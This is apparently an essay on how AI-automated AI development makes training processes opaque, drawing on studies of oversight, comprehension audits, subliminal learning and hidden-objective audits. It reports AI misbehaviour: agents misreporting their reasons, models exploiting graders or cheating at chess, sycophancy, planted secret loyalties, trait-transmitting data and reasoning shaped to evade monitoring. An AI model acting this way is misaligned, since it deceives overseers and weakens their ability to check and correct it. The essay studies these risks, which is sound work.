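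The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related argument by Symons and Jack Horner, who hold that ordinary statistics cannot describe how errors are distributed in software. Suppose a program has 100 million possible paths through its code and one of them contains an error. A million tests of randomly chosen paths would have only a 1% chance of finding it. If users' inputs are spread over the paths in the same way, users will rarely encounter the error. But if a new application sends every input down the faulty path, the program's excellent record is no evidence that it will work there.

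Durán could reply that he defines a reliable system as one that would usually give correct results over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not yet occurred, rather than as one with a good record. This definition is better, but people still have to find out how wide the range is. Climate scientists have some guidance, because the laws of physics will be the same in 2090, but users of a network whose learned rule nobody knows often have no comparable guidance. Alvarado adds that people need to know how a system can fail, and they may have to look inside it to find out.

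### Specifications

Before anyone can prove that a product is correct, somebody has to state what "correct" means. A sorting program is correct if its output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Without the second condition, a program that always returned an empty list would pass. With both conditions, a proof checker could certify a sorting program written by an AI system, however strange its code. Cap sets and minimum spanning trees have equally complete specifications.

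The model that found the Navier–Stokes proof is a large neural network with no such specification. The proof does not guarantee that anything else the model writes is correct. A checker can still verify many of its individual answers, such as a sum or another proof. Duede and Davey leave open how far similar checkers could help in science outside mathematics.

People can also specify some properties of a general-purpose network as a whole, such as a 500-word limit on every answer. But they use it for more tasks than anyone could list, and for most of these nobody has an exact definition of a good answer. A child and a physicist who ask *nanochat* why the sky is blue need different answers, because a good answer depends on what the person already knows and wants to find out.

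## What becomes opaque when AI systems do the development

Nobody can specify a good answer to every question a user might ask *nanochat*, but Karpathy can explain how he designed its training procedure. If AI systems design such procedures, people may lose several kinds of knowledge, though each loss has a precedent.

| What people may no longer know | An older counterpart |
|---|---|
| The rule by which training changes a network | Programs that a computer assembled by genetic programming |
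| What the code does | Machine instructions that a compiler produces |
| Everything that happened during development | The individual steps of a climate simulation |
| The reasons for design choices | Kludges whose authors have left |
| What the designers told one another | The jargon of a trade |
| How the designer works | The brain of a human engineer |

Whether AI-automated development adds a new kind of opacity, or only more of a familiar kind, depends on how close these counterparts are.

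### How much of the work AI systems do

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI laboratories measure how much of their research and development AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the laboratories divide their computing power. By Anthropic's count, Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy.

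According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. Anthropic therefore relied on Claude to judge how much of the work Claude does, and the ratings could be too high or too low.

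An AI system "leads" a task when it completes most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result, according to the definition Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They point out that the person can do all this without understanding the work.

According to Bodkin and colleagues, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it. Engineers can approve code without understanding it. The 75% is a share of code, whereas Anthropic's 26% is a share of research and development work, so the two figures do not show which company has automated more.

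How far AI systems will take over AI development is disputed. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants with strong views fell into two camps. One expected AI systems to take over nearly all the work and become far more capable than people, while human understanding of the process dropped towards zero. The other expected progress to level off because some tasks would be hard to automate, which would keep people closely involved. For example, if coding takes up 80% of researchers' time and AI makes it instantaneous, the researchers work only five times as fast, because the other 20% takes as long as before.

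Toner and colleagues doubt that new evidence will settle the matter in advance, because each camp can explain away results that seem to favour the other. Anthropic's later figures, for example, can be read either way. Someone who expects rapid progress can project the rise from 1% to 26% forward, while someone who expects a plateau can answer that the tasks automated so far were unusually easy to describe and check. For now, all of this is still what Humphreys called the hybrid scenario.

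### Learning algorithms that nobody can state

Engineers can write down today's update rules in a few lines. Suppose an AI system replaced such a rule with a small network that takes in recent gradients of the loss and outputs the change to each weight. Engineers could run this network and print its weights, but they could no longer state the rule that training follows. In Creel's terms, the learning procedure would lose its functional transparency.

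People would know as little about the learning algorithm as they already know about most learned algorithms. That would be a serious loss, but a familiar kind of ignorance. Genetic programming had long since produced ordinary programs that people did not understand.

Engineers can sometimes state a strange rule without knowing why it works. For example, an agent might find that training goes better if every seventh step uses a learning rate of 0.13 instead of 0.1. Anyone can state this rule and carry it out by hand, but engineers don't know why it should be every seventh step. The same is true of an update rule with forty terms, if each term is readable.

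It is unclear how well AI systems can invent learning algorithms. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* describes The AI Scientist, a system that produces whole machine learning papers. Reviewers accepted one of its three submissions to a workshop, where standards are lower than at a main conference, and the system's common faults included naive or underdeveloped ideas. Outside machine learning, GPT-6.2 Astra supplied the main ideas for the linear-time spanning tree algorithm, and people then simplified the result until others could follow it.

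*Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* is more pessimistic about what people will be able to follow. It distinguishes AI systems with opaque inner workings from those with unintelligible outputs, such as AI-designed computer chips that are too complex for engineers to understand. From this it infers that science beyond human comprehension is highly plausible. The chips are weaker evidence than they seem. Engineers who cannot follow a chip's layout can still test whether it adds and multiplies correctly, so the strangeness of the layout matters little. A learning algorithm for a general-purpose network has no such complete test.

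### Code that nobody has read

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs that people are reading less of the code in AI projects. They collected pull requests (proposed changes that other programmers can review before adding them to shared code) from 2,135 open-source repositories belonging to 224 organisations. They compared the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the period from October 2025 to June 2026. They identified AI's work by traces such as a line in the records crediting Claude. By the second quarter of 2026, they found traces in 17% of pull requests. This figure is a minimum because many tools leave no trace.

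The median output of 337 regular contributors rose from about 6,300 lines of code a quarter to 17,700. The share of changes that another person reviewed stayed close to 80% where the researchers found no trace of AI. It was typically about eight percentage points lower where they found some, but this gap disappeared when they weighted projects by their number of contributors.

Human review fell most for 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk, from about half of their changes in early 2024 to 20% in June 2026. But the June figure was 44% in projects that were active throughout the study, so much of the drop comes from other projects. Bodkin and colleagues also didn't establish how many of the 42 accounts used AI.

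They put more weight on the comments that reviewers leave beside particular lines. The last row of the table follows from their monthly figures.

| Changes that a person reviewed | Early 2024, no AI traces | June 2026, no AI traces | June 2026, AI traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Average length in lines | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

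Comments per line fell by more than half, which Bodkin and colleagues take to suggest that reviewers pay less attention. But comments per change fell by only about a quarter, and in June 2026 they were the same for changes with and without traces of AI. Reviewers seem to be doing slightly less on each change, while changes have become much longer. The line counts include automatically generated files, which few people would ever have read, so the true decline in attention may be smaller still. The decline may be larger inside AI companies, which Bodkin and colleagues could not observe. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who writes that he barely looks at raw code anymore, and a pseudonymous colleague of his who says that people now have to ask one copy of a model to read what another has written.

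A program that nobody has read is opaque to everyone under Humphreys's weaker definition, even if it is ten lines long. This opacity is not essential, because somebody can end it by reading the program. Programmers have relied on unread code for decades, since hardly anyone looks at the machine instructions a compiler produces. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) use a similar comparison in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* to explain how automation might help people stay in control. They note that higher-level programming languages let developers write more complicated software that still does roughly what they intended.

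An AI agent that writes code is like a compiler only up to a point. A compiler follows fixed rules that preserve the meaning of the programmer's code, which already contains every decision that matters. If the programmer instead asks an agent in plain English to remove faulty examples from the training data, the agent has to decide what counts as faulty, and she has to read the agent's code to find out what it decided.

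Nobody may ever have understood code that an agent wrote and no person has read, whereas someone usually understood each part of an old human-written program when writing it, even if that person has since forgotten it or left the company. People can still come to understand the agent's code by reading it later, provided that they remain able to read code well. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Using AI impaired the developers' understanding of concepts, code reading and debugging, and on average did not save them much time.

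### Records too long to survey

Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, according to IT之家. One automatic monitor checks actions before an agent carries them out, and it blocked about one in 47,000. Another examines finished work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which go to people.

If one person checked a decision every second for eight hours a day, a month's decisions would take about 95 years to check, as would the billion payments in the bank's ledger. A thousand people could do it in about 35 days, but they would slowly fall behind because the agents would make the next billion decisions in 31 days. This opacity comes from volume, and a laboratory could in principle remove it by hiring more people or slowing the agents down.

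Sampling is cheaper. If a share p of items is faulty and someone checks n of them at random, her chance of finding at least one fault is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Sampling can show how common ordinary faults are, but it is a poor way to find a rare one. If a quarter of a system's decisions are faulty, a reviewer who checks 17 at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one faulty decision. If one in ten is faulty, she needs 22 checks for a 90% chance. If one in a million is faulty, she needs about 2.3 million checks for the same 90% chance.

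People who review only a sample of an AI system's changes learn little about how its decisions fit together. Suppose an agent kept its 812th change to a training procedure only because the 340th had altered the dataset. Someone who looks at a random 1% of the changes has a one in 10,000 chance of seeing both. She could find nothing wrong with any change in her sample and still not know why the procedure ended up the way it did.

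Whether this is essential opacity depends on whether a short explanation exists. If somebody can sum up the two changes by saying that the new dataset made larger batches worthwhile, then the long record only made that explanation hard to find. If the result depends on thousands of interacting changes, and no account of them is short enough for a person to take in, Humphreys's stronger definition applies. Nobody can tell from the record's length which case this is. Zednik also points out that different people need different explanations. A regulator who wants to know which data the agents used may need to look at almost none of the billion decisions.

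Information can also be out of reach for organisational reasons. *Update Opacity* (2026) takes its title from Hatherley's term for a situation in which an AI system gives a different output for the same input after an update, and its user cannot explain why. The explanation may exist but be hard to find in technical documents, spread across several departments, or unavailable before the user has to decide. These obstacles do not come from the limits of human understanding, and better record-keeping would reduce them.

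AI-automated development should be easier to survey than human development in one respect, because the record of the work is more complete, though also much longer. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents leave extensive logs, written reasoning and stored internal activity, and that a company can monitor them continuously in a way that would be unacceptable with people. By contrast, Karpathy's table of training times contains nothing about what he was thinking between experiments.

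### Reasons that are missing or misreported

A person can understand a learning procedure's algorithm, code and runs without knowing why its designer chose it, so opacity of design reasons seems to fall outside Creel's three forms. If the designer is an AI agent, though, someone could defend Creel by arguing that design is now itself a computation, so her three forms also apply to the agent. Anyone who knew the agent's algorithm and what happened when it ran would know what led it to, for example, double the batch size. Its reasons would then fall under run transparency, applied to the design stage instead of the learning procedure.

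This defence works for only one meaning of "reason". A reason may be what moved the designer, or it may be what makes the choice a good one. Suppose the agent doubled the batch size because a comment in an old file recommended it, and the larger batch helped because the processors had been idle half the time. A full account of the agent's run would include the comment but might not include the idle processors, since the agent never checked them. Yet that fact about the machines explains why doubling the batch size was the right operation to perform, which is the sort of question Marr asked about the cash register.

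So Creel's forms can cover opacity about what led a designer to a choice, as long as the designer is a computational system. They do not cover opacity about what justifies the design, whether the designer is a person or a machine. The justification is usually more useful to know. An engineer who knows about the idle processors can tell that the larger batch may no longer help on new machines, while one who knows only about the comment cannot.

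The reasons for design choices went missing before AI, as the kludges in climate models show. AI agents write many more explanations than people ever did, but some are unreliable. The AI Scientist's common faults included inaccurate citations and code that implemented a paper's main idea incorrectly, so a reader who trusted the text could be mistaken about what the system had done.

False reports of reasons are harder to catch than false reports of methods or results, which people can discover by reading the code or repeating the experiment. If an agent writes that it chose a larger batch to reduce noise, when in fact it followed an old comment, repeating the experiment won't reveal this, because the result is the same whatever the reason was.

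The obvious objection is that human designers are no better. Machine learning researchers try many things, keep what works and think of an explanation later. Often the explanation is wrong, and sometimes there is nothing to explain. If someone tests a hundred equally good variants and their scores differ only by chance, the best score will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. A researcher who publishes that variant with a theory of why it works is explaining a result that was due to chance.

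Much of this is true, so the difference between human and AI designers isn't simply that humans have reasons and AI systems don't. But when a researcher explains a choice, her colleagues can draw on a lifetime's experience of how people think and roughly when they fool themselves. They have had much less time to learn how AI systems go wrong.

On the other hand, people can test an AI system's stated reasons in a way they can't test a human engineer's, because they can restore the system to its state before the decision, change one thing and let it decide again. Suppose it gives idle processors as its reason for choosing the larger batch. They can rerun the decision a hundred times with records that show busy processors. If it still chooses the larger batch in 95 of those runs, idle processors were not the reason. Such tests cost money, and laboratories would have to keep the necessary records,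 but they could make an AI designer's reasons less opaque than a person's.

### Exchanges among agents

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL named two of these problems in the journal *Science* in June 2026. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* explains that operational opacity arises when people can see a system's outcomes but increasingly struggle to explain the mechanisms behind them. Horvitz and West connect it with AI systems that design and refine other AI systems, in "recursive cycles that can outpace human understanding". Interactional opacity arises when agents communicate with one another in ways that drift from human language and reasoning. Their behavior may remain coherent among themselves but be hard for people to interpret.

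Operational opacity covers both process and product. People may be unable to explain how an AI system improved its successor, or how the successor now answers questions. Horvitz and West suggest that systems which contribute to their own development should also produce explanations and supporting information for people to examine. This would mostly help with the design process, and the explanations could misreport the systems' reasons unless the supporting information allowed people to check them.

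Interactional opacity is more specific, but it too has more than one source. The agents that found the Navier–Stokes proof sent 2.7 million messages, too many to read even if each is in plain English. Agents might also develop a shorthand in which "K7", for example, means "repeat the last test with a larger batch". An outsider could learn what the term means by looking up where the agents first used it or by watching what they do after receiving it.

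A harder case would arise if agents exchanged long lists of numbers from their inner layers instead of words. People would then face what Alvarado and Humphreys called representational opacity, because the messages would not be in a form they can interpret. This opacity already exists inside single networks, but it would be new between members of a research team, since human researchers have always discussed their work in human language. Horvitz and West recommend encouraging communication that people can understand, which seems much easier while agents still mostly write text.

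Partial understanding can be enough to catch a problem early, so they do not ask people to understand every line of code or every parameter. They also worry that people will "gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI". This risk has little to do with complexity, because people who have lost interest won't open even a readable log.

### Designers that are opaque themselves

When a large network designs the training procedure for its successor, the network's product opacity becomes part of the successor's process opacity. People do not know how the first network works, so they do not know how it arrived at that procedure.

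A human engineer's brain is opaque in much the same way. Nobody, including the engineer, can trace her decision to use a larger batch through her neurons. If an opaque designer made a design process unacceptable, people could never have accepted any design.

AI systems can design their successors, whereas human engineers do not build the next generation of engineers' brains. Suppose people design the training of network A, A designs the training of B, and B designs the training of C. To explain why C's update rule has a certain term, someone may have to find out how B works, which depends on how A designed its training. Each generation adds a step between the newest network and the last decision a person made. The idea of machines that make machines is much older than computers. In an earlier post, *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, Schliesser finds it in a book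 that the theologian William Paley published in 1802.

The chain matters less if someone can justify the design independently. If an engineer can prove that the term in C's update rule keeps the signal from fading, she doesn't need to know how B came up with it, just as mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how an AI system found it. She has to rely on the history only when such a justification is missing.

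None of these forms of ignorance is entirely new to computing. Deep learning already involved unreadable rules, records too long to read, and weights that nobody had a reason for, but these were confined to training and the trained network. A person normally made the design decisions and could be asked about them. A design process in which no person ever knew the reasons is new for machine learning at this scale.

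### Has AI only intensified an old problem?

Schliesser holds that large language models intensify an existing problem of government rather than create a new one. Rulers cannot be everywhere at once, so they set up bureaucracies to inform them. The bureaucracies also become hard to survey, so rulers appoint auditors, specialists and courts to manage that. When organisations put language models into such processes, they replace steps that someone could have surveyed and rearrange the rest around the models. He expects more institutions to develop in response.

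His earlier post traces this kind of opacity to the division of labour. Adam Smith remarked in 1776 that countless people contribute to an ordinary labourer's few comforts. But dividing up work need not make it opaque. During the French Revolution, Gaspard de Prony had many people calculate large mathematical tables, each doing simple sums. They did not need to understand the whole calculation, because a leading mathematician understood it and could check any step. Charles Babbage later modelled his calculating engine on this arrangement.

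A laboratory full of AI agents could resemble either case. If a researcher divides up the work and knows how the parts fit together, she has the mathematician's role, even if she reads few of the agents' messages. If an agent divides up the work instead, perhaps no person has that role.

Schliesser argues that people learn less than usual from their mistakes when language models fail. After an air crash, investigators reassemble the wreckage and read the flight recorders until they can reconstruct what went wrong. With a language model, he says, it may be impossible to be confident which instructions or internal states caused a failure, and nothing like a flight recorder exists.

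Readers of Schliesser's post disagreed about how different this is from relying on people. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran commented that much of the opacity resembles that of relying on human experts, and that language models are undoing the transparency that earlier computers brought. D. S. Battistoli replied that a ruler can at least send an auditor to find out afterwards why officials acted as they did, but no auditor could do this with a language model.

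Anthropic's researchers traced Claude's Russian answers to their cause, though they relied partly on what people knew about the training data. This shows that Battistoli's claim is too strong, and on the whole it supports Schliesser's view. Investigation after the fact is possible, as it is with a bureaucracy, but it gets harder when fewer people knew what was going on.

### Measuring oversight and testing understanding

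If the change is mostly one of degree, it should be measurable. Chan and colleagues say that someone has oversight of AI research and development to the extent that she understands the process and exercises informed control over it. They focus on the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the process needs and how much it gets.

Suppose a laboratory's staff should review 100 important changes a week and manage to review them all. Agents then raise the number that need review to 300, while AI tools let the staff review 200. The staff now review twice as much as before, but the gap between the changes they should review and those they do review has grown from zero to 100 a week. Better tools or less error-prone agents could have closed it. Chan and colleagues list reasons why automation could narrow or widen this gap. It may free researchers to spend more time on oversight,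 or it may deprive them of the hands-on knowledge they need to notice errors.

They therefore propose 14 measurements, including how researchers spend their time, how often AI systems subvert the research process, and how many defects escaped review and for how long. Bodkin and colleagues object that none of these indicates when automation has gone too far, and propose testing people's understanding directly, in what they call comprehension audits.

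Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as a new training recipe, and study it before telling the people responsible. Those people would then be called at short notice to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, where they would explain the work without help from AI. No one person would have to know everything, but at least one of them would have to understand each important aspect. If the group failed, the laboratory could not release anything that depended on the work until the group showed that it understood the work. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its permission to release systems.

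In a hypothetical audit, a team has built software that gives each trained model a combined score for accuracy, reliability and safety, and passes the highest-scoring one on to other teams. AI agents wrote about 70% of the code, and people reviewed every change. The auditor asks what happens to a training run that stops early, and the team's leader answers that the software leaves it out. A colleague checks the code and finds that it fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a model that was never tested for safety can receive a middling safety score and still be chosen. Nobody knows whether this has happened, and the team fails the audit.

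Somebody had looked at every one of this team's changes, so the example also shows that a high review rate proves little, including the 80% in Bodkin and colleagues' own study.

In their other example, an engineer repeated a test after a strange result and reported only the second run. She can describe what she did and why she was in a hurry, but admits she cannot justify leaving out the first run. She passes the comprehension audit, with advice to be more careful. Bodkin and colleagues reasonably want to separate poor judgement from poor understanding, but this means the audit mainly tests whether people know what they did and what motivated them. A team could pass without a good justification for its design, as long as it knew that it lacked one.

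No laboratory has tried such an audit. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would last three months and take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the staff's. They concede that if a pilot found no gaps in the staff's understanding, it would be unclear whether there were none or the audits were too weak to find them.

Under the standard Bodkin and colleagues propose, somebody in the group must thoroughly understand the architecture, the code and the process that led to them. The standard requires no more understanding of the trained network's internal workings than the field as a whole has. An engineer who fully understands the training procedure could therefore meet the standard without being able to explain any of the resulting weights.

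## Whether an opaque design process matters when the weights are already opaque

A sceptic could ask why Bodkin and colleagues want people to understand the training procedure at all. If nobody can say what the weights do, it seems to make little difference whether anybody understood the procedure that produced them. Written out, the argument is:

1. How a trained network behaves depends only on its weights and its inputs.
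2. The design process can therefore affect the network's behaviour only through the weights.
3. Nobody can read the weights of a large network, whoever designed its training procedure.
4. So people who lose sight of the design process lose nothing that would help them know how the network will behave.

The claim that behaviour depends only on weights and inputs is almost right. A language model's answer also depends on random choices and on the software around the model, but an engineer can count these as inputs. Søgaard's identical networks also support the claim, since a network that came about by chance would behave exactly like an identical trained one. If the claim is true, the second premise follows.

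The third premise is true of large networks as wholes, although researchers can now read parts of them. But it leaves out that some networks are more opaque than others. An AI designer that aimed only at a low loss might choose an architecture that writes out less of its reasoning, leaving people less to read. The sceptic can answer that such a network would be just as hard to read if people had chosen the architecture.

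The conclusion does not follow. Two pills with the same chemical composition have the same effects, whichever factories made them. A chemist who has analysed a pill can therefore ignore the factory, but a patient who can't analyse it would still want to know whether its factory often contaminates its products.

The same distinction holds for networks. Let B be a fact about how a network will behave, W everything that its weights imply about this, H its history and T the results of testing it. The premises give

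P(B | W, H) = P(B | W)

so history adds nothing for someone who knows W. The sceptic needs a different equation, P(B | T, H) = P(B | T), for people who have only test results, and the premises don't give that one. Having the file of weights is not enough to know W, just as knowing the rule for halving and tripling is not enough to know how many steps 27 will take.

The third premise therefore weakens the sceptic's argument, because the less people can read in the weights, the more they have to rely on other evidence, including the network's history.

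### What a passed test leaves open

An example with invented numbers shows how much a network's training history could matter. Suppose 2% of networks have a hidden flaw if people understand the training procedure, and 10% if people don't. A flawed network passes testing half the time, and a sound one always passes.

| | Procedure that people understand | Procedure that nobody understands |
|---|---|---|
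| Flawed networks per 1,000 | 20 | 100 |
| Flawed networks that pass | 10 | 50 |
| Sound networks that pass | 980 | 900 |
| Chance that a network is flawed, given that it passed | 1.0% | 5.3% |

The two networks have the same test result, but the second is about five times as likely to be flawed. With a perfect test, no flawed network would pass, so the history would no longer matter. The Navier–Stokes proof is close to this case because Lean checks every step.

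More testing can make up for the missing knowledge if each new test is independent of the others. If the network from the opaque procedure passes three such tests, the chance that it is flawed falls to 1.4%, and after four to 0.7%. But real tests often miss the same things. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had done well in standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy, so a dozen more of the same kind would probably have missed it too. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

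OpenAI knew it had added a training reward based on whether users gave an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so a tester who considered this reward might have checked for flattery before the launch. Knowledge of the process can help testers only if they use it to decide what to look for.

A later incident shows people treating a fact about training as evidence. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the written reasoning of several released models during some training runs. Such grading might teach a model to write reasoning that scores well, which would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. OpenAI found no clear sign of this but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* gives one reviewer's estimate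 that the investigation removed 80% of the concern the mistake would otherwise have caused. The mistake was a fact about how OpenAI had trained the models, so on the sceptic's view it should not have caused any concern.

### Whether an opaque procedure is riskier

The example depends on flaws being five times as common under an opaque procedure, which may not be true. Chan and colleagues write that AI systems may make more errors than people because they lack some ability, because somebody has tampered with their training data, or because they have learned to exploit the way people score their work. They also write that more capable systems may make fewer errors than people. If only 1% of the networks from an AI-designed procedure were flawed, a network that passed the test would have a 0.5% chance of being flawed, and it would be sensible to prefer it to one from the procedure that people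 understand.

To prefer them, people would need evidence of that 1%. A computational reliabilist would accept a long record of success as evidence, even if nobody understood the procedure. But a new procedure has no record, and a record includes only the flaws that somebody has found. If the tests never detect a certain kind of flaw, a thousand networks could all have it and still be counted as successes.

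Not understanding a procedure may also make people less certain about the risk without making the risk any higher. Suppose someone thinks an opaque procedure is equally likely to have a flaw rate of 0% or 4%. For a single network, this is equivalent to a known rate of 2%, and the chance that the network is flawed after passing a test is again 1.0%. Ignorance of the design raises the estimate only if people have reason to expect worse results from designs they don't understand.

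### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning, an effect that Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, gives one such reason. A language model, the teacher, receives an instruction such as "You love owls" and then continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers, and train a second model, the student, on the rest. The student starts from the same network as the teacher and never sees the instruction, but after training it often names the owl as its favourite animal.

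A model with two weights, u and v, shows how this can happen. Suppose its answer to a question about numbers is u + v, and u alone determines the strength of its preference for owls. Two copies of the model, a teacher and a student, start with u = v = 0. Raising the teacher's u to 1 changes its answer to the number question to 1. Gradient descent then trains the student to give the same answer. Since u and v contribute equally to the sum, training raises both by the same amount until each is 0.5. The student's preference for owls is now half as strong as the teacher's, although it was trained only on numbers. If the model used separate weights for numbers and owls, the same training would not change its preference for owls.

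Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result, which *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains. If the two models start from the same weights and the teacher's outputs reveal enough about how it has changed, the student's first training step moves it partly in the teacher's direction. The theorem does not guarantee this for later steps once the teacher has moved far from the starting point.

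*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that a student model can pick up more worrying traits from its teacher than a liking for owls. In one experiment, the teacher had been trained to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number lists answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to none with men's names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated in a computer chess game, and a student trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In both experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next pieces of text, which carry more information than the numbers alone.

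Researchers have disagreed about how robust the effect is. Many train their student models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a correction to each table of weights. The rank limits how complicated the correction can be. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports that training all the weights failed to pass on a preference in three models.

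Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, showed that these results depended on the details of training. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank. When Feng and colleagues used the best rate for each rank, students with the lowest ranks acquired the preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 correction named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all weights trainable. With 500,000 lists, students with all weights trainable also acquired the preference strongly, so the effect is not just an artefact of LoRA.

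People who read the training data in these experiments find only numbers, but if they know which model wrote the numbers and under what instruction, they have a reason to ask the student model about cats. The origin of data can therefore be evidence of a flaw that reading the data would not reveal. Feng and colleagues add that anyone who checks AI-written data should consider how a laboratory will use it, since the same lists can have almost no effect in one training procedure and a large effect in another.

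Knowing how a model was trained can also make a test more sensitive. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves, and they included the model's standard opening instruction ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud…") in every training example. When they asked the student about animals with this instruction, its answers mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time. Without it, the figure was 12.9%, not far above the baseline of 8.9%. A tester who didn't know the format of the training examples could easily leave the instruction out and conclude that the student had no special preference for wolves.

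In these cases, a fairly simple log of which model wrote each file, and under which instruction, would be enough to raise suspicion, even if no one understood why the training procedure worked. The experiments therefore support tracking where data came from, but they provide little evidence on whether it helps to know the reasons behind a design.

Another method that Feng and colleagues studied, logit-linear selection, is closer to a design decision. Nobody has to write any new data. The researchers start from existing pairs of answers, in which people or models preferred one answer to the other. They then score each pair by how much an instruction such as "You really love owls" increases a model's leaning towards the preferred answer:

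w = log(p⁺/p⁻ with the instruction) − log(p⁺/p⁻ without it)

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the model's probabilities for the preferred and the rejected answer. If the preferred answer is twice as likely as the rejected one without the instruction and six times as likely with it, w is log 3, or about 1.1. Training a student on the highest-scoring pairs can give it a preference for owls. An inspector could read every pair and find nothing wrong, because the bias comes from which pairs were selected. An AI agent that filtered data by a complicated score it had devised could introduce a bias like this by accident, and people who didn't understand the score would have little reason to suspect it.

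There is also evidence that inspecting the finished network can replace knowledge of the data. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) developed a "weight lens", which translates the change in a student's weights into the words that the change makes more likely. It identified the trait of nearly every student they trained, without using the training data. This supports the sceptic, since a good enough lens would make the origin of the data irrelevant. But the method requires knowing what training changed, which is itself a fact about the network's history. They also tested it on simple traits, such as animals and colours, in students that had each learned one trait through a small LoRA correction. A large model learns many things at once, so picking out the one that matters would probably be much harder.

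### What auditors can find

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues studied whether people can find a flaw that somebody else has trained into a network. They trained a language model to do whatever it predicted its grading system would score highly, even where the grading system was wrong. Four teams then investigated the model without being told its objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the objective, while the fourth team, which could only send the model questions, did not.

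This suggests that auditors benefit from more access, but it does not show how much the training data helped, because the successful teams also had the weights. Four teams are also too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill. None of the teams had an explanation from the people who designed the training. The experiment varied only how much material the auditors had, so it does not show what difference it makes when nobody understands the design.

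*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of 56 models. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and most of the models rarely admitted to it. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per attempt. When it could only chat with the model, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. This rose to 58.0% with its best tool, in which another AI model writes many different texts for the audited model to continue. Tools for looking inside the network helped with some models but did less well overall.

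Given these figures, the assumption that half of all flawed networks pass testing seems reasonable, though imprecise. The agent knew there was something to find, which a laboratory tester usually does not. But it ran on a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger investigator might find more.

Success also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent identified the behaviour in more than 80% of attempts if the audited model had learned it from documents that described it, but the tool helped much less if the model had learned it from sample conversations. *How to train your model organism* (2026) similarly reports that auditors did better with models that readily put their planted biases into words. Looking inside the network helped auditors find racial biases, but one of the methods for doing so made them worse at finding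 age biases.

The way a laboratory trains a network therefore affects both how likely the network is to have a flaw and how likely testing is to miss it. In the example, flawed networks from both procedures passed half the time. If those from the opaque procedure passed 80% of the time instead, one of its networks that passed would have an 8.2% chance of being flawed, rather than 5.3%. Someone who doesn't understand a procedure may misjudge both how often it produces flawed networks and how often those networks pass.

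### Tracing a failure to its cause

Even a perfect test would not tell people why a network fails or what to change. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI traced a harmless fault. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the habit got worse in later models. Staff noticed that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. They then compared answers from training that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creatures higher. OpenAI removed this reward and filtered creature words out of the training data.

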